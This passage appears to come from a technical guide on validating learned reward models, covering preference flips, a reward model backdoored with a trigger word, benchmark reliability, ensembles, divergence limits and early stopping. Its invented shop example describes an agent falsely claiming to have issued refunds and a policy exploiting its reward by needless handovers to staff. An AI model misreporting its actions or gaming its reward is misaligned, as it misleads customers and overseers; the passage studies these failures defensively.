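*Preference Instability in Reward Models* shows how easily such flips can occur. In one test, the researchers had GPT-4o repeatedly replace the words that most affected the score with words of similar meaning until the ranking changed. In another, they added a warning to the better reply and a reassurance to the worse one. In a third, they used a reward model that someone had deliberately trained on corrupted data so that a single trigger word in the prompt reversed its preferences. Flips also occurred in recent reward models with top scores on public benchmarks.

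The researchers then looked for signs of the flips inside the reward models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. A classifier trained on these features detected the altered pairs far better than one trained on the raw activity, which often did little better than guessing on paraphrases. This suggests that some flips come from a small set of unreliable features, which a developer could monitor. But the main tests used the same kinds of alteration to train and test the classifier, so they provide less evidence about faults nobody has thought of.

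The altered pairs came from a deliberate search for flips, so they show what an optimizer might exploit, not how often ordinary rewording causes a flip. A developer would want to know both the flip rate under random paraphrases and how many pairs flip when a program searches for the worst paraphrase.

A reward model can also be too insensitive. One that scored replies only by length would pass any test that left the length unchanged. The developer should therefore also make changes that ought to lower the score, such as replacing a correct dose with a dangerous one or removing the parcel from the final image, and check that it falls. Michaud and colleagues did this by removing the goal block from their images.

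### Whether public benchmarks can replace local labels

Public benchmarks contain thousands of labelled examples, but the evidence supports using their published scores instead of local labelling only for a quick first selection.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is one of the more careful benchmarks. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. Most of the prompts come from real users and had not appeared in earlier benchmarks. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct reply out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The researchers also used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 replies on seven other tests, and the benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results. A published score is therefore quite informative for best-of-n sampling on similar tasks.

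The benchmark score predicted results in reinforcement learning much less well. Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO on 17 of the reward models. Reward models with low scores produced poor policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Some high-scoring reward models did badly because they came from a differently trained version of the language model than the policy did, or because their training prompts differed from those used in PPO. A difference in prompts is a change of environment, and the benchmark score did not reveal the problem. The researchers recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own model and data instead of using the published model directly.

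Other studies have found weaker or reversed relationships. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among the best reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse policies.

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) found that language models performed best after training with moderately accurate reward models, not the most accurate ones. Wen's group measured the rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench and the policy's performance. It was 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for PPO, even though they tested the policies on the benchmark's own prompts.

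*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that the spread of a reward model's scores affects training, apart from its accuracy. If a reward model ranks every reply correctly but scores them 1.00, 1.01 and 1.02, the policy receives only a weak signal and may improve slowly. The rollout method can therefore reject a correct reward because the policy trained on it performs poorly. A developer can check the spread on the local sample without any labels.

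The choice of prompts also affects how well a sample predicts the results of optimization. When Wen's group used best-of-n sampling on mathematics problems, accuracy on mathematics pairs had a correlation of 0.61 with the results, while accuracy on chat, programming and safety pairs had correlations of only 0.24 to 0.34. With PPO, accuracy in none of the categories predicted the mathematics results well. Agnihotri and Kapoor found that which of two reward models scores higher can depend on the task. A reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs beat their judge by 95% to 89% on RM-Bench, a public benchmark, but their judge won by 74% to 67% when the task was to say whether a language model's answer was correct.

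Benchmarks for agents are newer, and the scores on them are lower. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduced Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of complete trajectories from language models that use tools. The best judge tested chose the better trajectory 70% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. No judge was best at everything. GPT-5 was right on 85% of the safety pairs, which are about refusing unsafe requests, but on only 46% of the hardest pairs about planning over several turns. Reward models that output a single score were right on 49% to 59% of the safety pairs, which is hard to distinguish from guessing because there were only 51 of them.

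Accuracy also fell sharply as trajectories grew longer, and several judges did worse than chance on inputs of more than 32,000 tokens. A reward model that does well on short replies may therefore be useless for an agent that works for hours, so the local sample should include trajectories as long as those the agent will produce. Newer judges may score higher than the ones in this study, but the study is mainly useful to developers for its list of typical mistakes. Judges favoured unnecessary tool calls, gave credit for repeating a failed call unchanged, and overlooked instructions that the user had changed partway through. A developer can build a few dozen pairs to test for each mistake, using the tools and requests that the agent will meet in the new environment.

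## Deciding whether to use, restrict or retrain the reward

No single check covers every way a learned reward can fail, so a developer has to combine several and decide what to do when their results conflict. Besides using or discarding the reward, the developer can usually collect more labels, adapt the reward model, or restrict how a policy trains on it.

### What each check needs and what it can miss

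| Check | What it needs | Cost | Failure it can catch | Failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of the training data | A description of the data and of the new task | A day or so of reading | A choice that the data never ranked | A wrong score where the data were sufficient |
| Distance from the training data | Unlabelled samples, and weights for most methods | Minutes to hours of compute | Unfamiliar content | A change in what people want |
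| Ensemble disagreement | Unlabelled samples, weights and the original labels | From a few extra output layers to several full training runs | Pairs whose order the data left open | Errors that all members share |
| EPIC distance | A second reward and varied transitions | Up to millions of reward values | Differences that matter under some dynamics | Errors that both rewards share, or faults in places the transitions omit |
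| DARD or STARC distance | A second reward and a simulator or transition model | Usually more than EPIC | Differences that matter under the new dynamics | Differences on transitions that the model omits |
| Labels on ordinary examples | People and a few hundred comparisons | Days of labelling | Frequent errors | Rare errors with high scores |
| Labels on best-of-n winners | People and the existing policy | About 50 labels and thousands of generated replies | Inflated scores on replies the policy sometimes writes | Replies that only a trained policy would write |
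| Edited examples | Existing labels | Hours | Dependence on wording, layout or another cue | Cues that nobody thought to change |

The table leaves out the cost of using the reward afterwards. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that scoring and maintenance also cost money, and that reward models that write a critique are usually slower than those that output only a number.

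### An order of work

It makes sense to start with the cheap checks, because their results show where to spend the expensive labels:

1. Decide what error rate or loss would make the reward unacceptable, before seeing any results.
2. Audit the training data.
3. Collect unlabelled samples from the new environment and measure their distance and the ensemble's disagreement.
4. Label some examples at random, some that raised alarms, and some best-of-n winners.
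5. If a second reward is available, use the labels to check it, then measure the distance between the two.
6. After any repair, test again on examples that played no part in it.

One failed check can be enough to reject the reward. A trustworthy reward never ranks a much worse policy above a better one, so a single serious counterexample shows that the reward can't be trusted. If people find that it gives its top scores to replies with invented facts, passing other checks doesn't make those scores correct. An alarm from an unlabelled test is weaker evidence because the scores may still be right, but it justifies waiting until someone has labelled the flagged examples.

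A pass shows only that the check found no counterexample among the cases it covered. Several passes add less than they seem to if the checks share a blind spot. Suppose 30% of proposed rewards have a harmful fault, and a check passes half of these and 90% of the sound ones. After one pass, the chance of a harmful fault is 19%. After passes on three such checks, it is 7% if the checks are independent, but still 19% if they always give the same answer. Adding members to an ensemble also helps less if they share a bias. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a policy trained on the average of such an ensemble approaches the best policy for the biased reward.

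### An invented example: from chat replies to customer service

An online shop has a reward model that it trained on 50,000 comparisons of single chat replies. The model ranks 82% of held-out chat pairs as people do. The shop wants to use it to train a customer-service agent, a language model that looks up orders, issues refunds and writes to customers. (The shop and all its numbers are invented.)

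The team sets two limits in advance. The reward must rank at least 75% of labelled pairs of conversations correctly. The agent may falsely tell the customer that it has taken an action, such as issuing a refund, in at most three of 50 conversations, each the highest-scoring of 100 samples.

The team finds in its audit that none of the 50,000 pairs contains tool output, so no label compares issuing a refund with only claiming to have issued one. The reward model's scores also include an unknown constant for each prompt. The team therefore decides to score each conversation once, at the end, and compare only conversations that start from the same request.

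Next, the team runs the existing agent on 600 logged requests in a test copy of the shop's system. The team sets the distance threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate, so about 6 conversations should raise an alarm, but 372 do. Nearly all of these contain raw order records. When the team removes the records, 30 alarms remain.

The ensemble results suggest the opposite. The team trains five reward models and compares their margins on 300 new pairs of conversations. Only 18 of these pairs have a spread across models above the 95th percentile for old pairs, and about 15 would be expected by chance.

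There are two explanations for the conflict. The order records may look strange but do no harm, in which case the distance test raised a false alarm. Or all five models may ignore the records and make the same mistakes. No further unlabelled test is likely to settle this, but the explanations predict different accuracies on pairs with a large distance and a small spread. The team labels 200 of those:

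| Pairs | Number | Ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Neither or both conversations contain a false claim | 158 | 131 (83%) |
| One conversation contains a false claim | 42 | 13 (31%) |
| All | 200 | 144 (72%) |

The overall accuracy is inconclusive because its 95% interval, 66% to 78%, includes the 75% limit. But the split shows a clear failure when one agent falsely claims to have done something. The reward usually prefers that conversation, and the interval for its accuracy, 17% to 45%, is entirely below chance. All five models apparently learned from chat data that customers like reassuring replies. The distance test correctly flagged a problem but couldn't identify it.

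The best-of-n test shows how much an optimizer would exploit this flaw. The existing agent makes false claims in about 12% of conversations, but 31 of the 50 winners contain one, far above the limit of three. The team decides not to train on this reward and looks for a way to repair or restrict it.

### Collecting labels and adapting the model

New labels are most useful on the behaviour that caused the failure. The shop can find this behaviour with little effort by checking what the agent told customers against the system's log. The team labels 600 new comparisons, half of which include a false claim, adds the log to the reward model's input, and retrains the model.

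The source of the replies matters as well as their subject. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports training language-model judges on answers from different models. Every judge improved on validation data like its training data, but judges trained on answers from models other than the policy did not improve results on the final task. The shop should therefore build its new comparisons from replies by the agent it plans to train.

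If labels are unavailable, a developer can try to adapt the reward model with unlabelled samples. DIAL, the 2025 critic-based method by Wu and Choudhury, does this by training the reward model to represent old and new inputs similarly. The table compares it with a reward model trained only on the old domain and one trained on labels from the new domain, with results averaged over the datasets in each setting.

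| Transfer | Old labels only | DIAL | New-domain labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
| Formal text to noisy internet posts | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| Ten labelled examples to a full safety dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 100% |
| Short arguments to full essays (rank correlation) | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

DIAL did as well as new labels for translation, but for essays it closed only about a seventh of the gap, and a simpler method that used no essays reached 0.562. Adaptation seems to work best when people want the same thing in both domains and only surface features differ.

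DIAL can also align the wrong things. Wu and Choudhury give an odd-one-out example in which the old task is to find a vegetable among fruit and the new task is to find a fruit among vegetables. The model can give fruit and vegetables matching features, do perfectly on the old task by learning "not fruit", and fail on the new one. In the shop, DIAL might match false reassurances with the friendly replies that chat users preferred. Adaptation alone is a poor remedy for this because no old label penalizes a false claim about a refund.

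### Sending uncertain cases to a stronger judge

A developer can keep a fast reward model for routine cases and send the rest to a slower, more accurate judge. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a model that compares two replies directly and estimates its uncertainty with a method similar to a Bayesian last layer. They sent pairs whose uncertainty exceeded a threshold to DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons before it answers, and compared this with sending the same number of pairs chosen at random.

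| Benchmark | Share sent to the judge | Accuracy, uncertain pairs sent | Accuracy, random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

The judge alone scored 92.3% on RewardBench and 88.1% on RM-Bench. On RewardBench, the reward model alone took 107 seconds, sending 9.2% of pairs to the judge took 245 seconds, and the judge alone took 1,113 seconds.

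The effect on trained policies was smaller. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the win rate rose from 28.1% without the judge to 29.8% when 18.3% of pairs went to it. Sending about the same share of pairs at random gave 28.5%, and sending smaller shares at random gave win rates below 28.1%, so differences of a point or two could be noise.

Routing by uncertainty can't help when the reward model is confidently wrong. The shop's ensemble had a large spread on only 18 of 300 pairs, so most false claims would not have reached a judge. A fixed rule works better here. Whenever the agent claims to have acted, the team sends the conversation to a judge that can read the log.

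### Limiting how far the policy may move

The usual way to keep a policy near behaviour that people have checked is to penalize its KL divergence from the initial policy. This penalty gives weak protection against rare replies that the reward greatly overrates. Suppose a policy raises the probability of one reply from one in a billion to one in a thousand. This adds only about 0.013 to the KL divergence, but if the reward overrates the reply by 10,000, the average reward rises by 10. The other 99.9% of replies are the same as before. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that they become rarer only slowly as they get larger, some policies get arbitrarily high reward and are no better than the initial one. The reward models measured in the paper appeared to have light-tailed errors, so this problem is worth testing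 for but has not been established in current models.

Laidlaw and colleagues recommend penalizing the chi-squared (χ²) divergence instead. It is the average of (p/q − 1)² over the initial policy's behaviour, where p and q are the frequencies of each behaviour under the new and initial policies. In the same example it is about 1,000, so the penalty would be large. They measure how often a policy reaches each situation as well as how it acts there, because a single different action, such as closing a customer's case, can change everything that follows.

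Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, show how strict the limit must be. Let ρ be the correlation between learned and true reward on the initial policy's behaviour, and let g be the gain in learned reward. With both rewards measured in standard deviations,

gain in true reward ≥ ρg − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − g²)

If the shop's retrained reward has a correlation ρ of 0.8 with people's ratings, a learned-reward gain of 0.5 with a χ² of 0.5 implies a true gain of at least 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1. If ρ were 0.6, the bound would be −0.1, and the new policy might be worse than the old one. The team can estimate ρ from its labelled sample. The bound assumes that the new policy never does anything the initial policy would not, because the correlation gives no information about behaviour outside that range.

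### Optimizing a cautious score

Instead of restricting the policy, a developer can lower the reward wherever it is uncertain. This kind of planning for new environments goes back to Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*. They studied rewards that a designer writes by hand, and treated the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, not as its definition. Their model makes the designer more likely to choose a reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

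P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour it produces in training)

"Inverse Reward Design" uses Bayes' rule to infer a range of possible true rewards from the written reward and the training environment. In its grid world, Lavaland, the designer thinks only of dirt, grass and targets. The training map contains no lava, so a reward that penalizes lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour there and are about equally likely. The robot samples several rewards from the range and picks the route with the best worst-case return across them. On maps with 5% lava, it entered lava much less often than a robot that optimized the written reward directly.

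The worst case is meaningless without a reference point. Suppose route 1 is worth 5 under one candidate reward and 1 under another, while route 2 is worth 2 under both. If route 2 is the reference and counts as zero, route 1 is worth 3 or −1. Its worst case is below zero, so the robot picks route 2. If route 1 is the reference instead, route 2 is worth −3 or 1, so the robot picks route 1. In preliminary tests, the average behaviour from training worked best as the reference.

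The method needs a reward that is a weighted sum of features. This kind of caution also keeps the robot away from good surprises, such as the giant pot of gold that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) took up that idea.

For language models, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to combine an ensemble's scores. Suppose five reward models give reply A scores of 4, 4, 4, 4 and −1, and all give reply B a score of 2. (Each model's average score for the prompt serves as its zero, which removes the unknown constants.)

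| Rule | Formula | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | average score | 3 | 2 |
| Worst case | lowest score | −1 | 2 |
| Variance-penalized | average − λ × variance, here with λ = 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

The mean prefers A even though one model considers it bad. The other two rules prefer B.

Coste's group used a large reward model in place of human judges and mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 replies, the true score eventually fell when using the mean rule, but not when using either of the two cautious rules. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which also reduced performance considerably.

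*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, from June 2026, derives all three rules from one formula. It imagines an adversary who can replace the ensemble's distribution of scores with a worse one, at a cost of β times the KL divergence between the two. The reward that remains after the adversary's best choice is

cautious reward = −β × log(average of exp(−r/β))

For reply A, this gives 2.78 with β = 10, 0.58 with β = 1 and −0.84 with β = 0.1. As β grows, changing the scores becomes too costly and the result approaches the mean of 3. As β shrinks, it approaches the lowest score, −1. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes exactly

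mean − variance/(2β)

which is the variance-penalized rule with λ = 1/(2β). *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* recommends this version for small ensembles, with β set to the strength of the policy's KL penalty.

Tuning λ on labelled examples from the new environment seems safer than deriving it from β. The derivation sets the two uses of β equal for simplicity, but they are separate choices. With a KL penalty of 0.01, the derived λ would be 50, whereas Coste and colleagues found that 0.5 worked best in best-of-n sampling. The normal approximation can also fall far below every member's score. For reply A with β = 0.1, it gives −17. With five members, the estimated variance also has a typical error of about 71%.

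None of these rules helps with an error that every member shares, such as the shop's preference for false claims. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) estimate uncertainty differently, by training a small network on typical replies to predict the reward model's internal features. They subtract the network's prediction error from the reward because this error tends to be larger on unusual replies. They trained the network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and picked the highest-scoring of up to 512 answers. The table shows the highest accuracy at any number of answers and the accuracy at 512.

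| Score used to pick answers | GSM8K, best | GSM8K, at 512 | BigBench-Hard, best | BigBench-Hard, at 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3% | 71.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 81.3% | 80.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on familiar problems, but ignoring the reward worked best on BigBench-Hard, a set of quite different reasoning tasks. Even with a penalty, a bad reward can be worse than no reward, so a developer should include "no reward" in the comparison.

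Sahoo and colleagues reported in June 2026 that training a policy conservatively, as a precaution before optimizing it against a reward, can make later reward hacking worse. They compared three versions of a model trained with direct preference optimization, which learns from preferences without a separate reward model. The versions differed in how strongly this training kept them close to the original model, and those kept closer scored higher on the measure of reward hacking.

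Their explanation is that conservative training makes a policy's replies less varied, which pushes later training towards the reward model's weak spots. The evidence for this is thin. The entropy of the replies, a measure of their variety, was almost the same for all three policies, and the proof in the paper's appendix shows entropy rising with the strength of the tie, whereas the explanation requires it to fall. The later training also used a stronger penalty for the more conservative policies, so the result can't be attributed to the earlier training alone. Still, a conservative starting policy doesn't replace the checks, and a developer who changes the starting policy should repeat the best-of-n test.

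### What to record before training starts

After retraining, the shop's team labels 200 fresh pairs. The reward ranks 168 correctly (84%, interval 79% to 89%), including 38 of the 44 in which one conversation contains a false claim. Of 50 new best-of-100 winners, two contain false claims. Both results meet the limits, but the true share of winners with false claims could be as high as 14%. The team therefore approves a short run with a KL penalty and sends every claimed action to the judge.

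The checks amount to a prediction that quality will rise with the reward. For training to be able to refute it, the team writes down beforehand:

- the versions of the reward model and the starting policy
- the average learned reward of the best-of-100 winners, which is 1.3
- 200 requests that it will use only for monitoring, and the share that the existing agent resolves, which is 64%
- how large a fall in that share would be harmful, and who will stop the run

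The record of the winners' rewards is useful because it needs no further labels. Once the policy's average reward passes 1.3, its conversations score higher than the ones people checked, so the earlier test no longer shows that the reward can be trusted on them.

The learned reward can't be used to decide when to stop optimizing, since it may keep rising after quality falls. *EvoRS* (2026) likewise concludes that researchers must test reliability on the replies a policy writes during optimization. Agnihotri and Kapoor ran such a test on every training answer. Their policy's answers grew longer without earning more reward, so a change in length alone doesn't show that a policy is exploiting the reward.

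*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes ending a run when its score on an independent evaluation falls twice in a row, and keeping the best earlier version. In a simulation where 60% of the runs eventually exploited their reward, this rule stopped 99% of those runs and 1.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping runs when the training loss levelled off caught 38% of the exploiting runs and ended 25% of the healthy ones.

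The simulated healthy runs kept improving, however, which makes false alarms unlikely. If quality merely stays level and the evaluations are noisy, two consecutive falls will occur by chance in about 77% of runs with ten evaluations. The shop therefore also requires the total fall to exceed 10 percentage points. People judge the agent's handling of the 200 monitoring requests every 40 steps:

| Step | Average learned reward | Requests resolved | Conversations handed to staff |
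|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 64% | 9% |
| 40 | 0.6 | 70% | 10% |
| 80 | 1.1 | 75% | 12% |
| 120 | 1.5 | 68% | 27% |
| 160 | 1.8 | 59% | 41% |

At step 120, the reward has passed 1.3 and the resolved share has fallen by 7 points, which could still be noise. By step 160, the share has fallen by 16 points in total, about 3.5 standard errors, so the team stops the run and restores the version from step 80. The agent had learned to apologize warmly and pass simple requests to staff. The reward scored this highly, but few of the best-of-100 winners did it, so nobody had noticed.

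The team can now label pairs that include needless handovers, retrain the reward model and try again. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found in simulations that repeating this cycle reduces overoptimization, though the improvement levels off after about three rounds. Starting each round from the original policy was the most robust choice, but it left the policy less room to improve.
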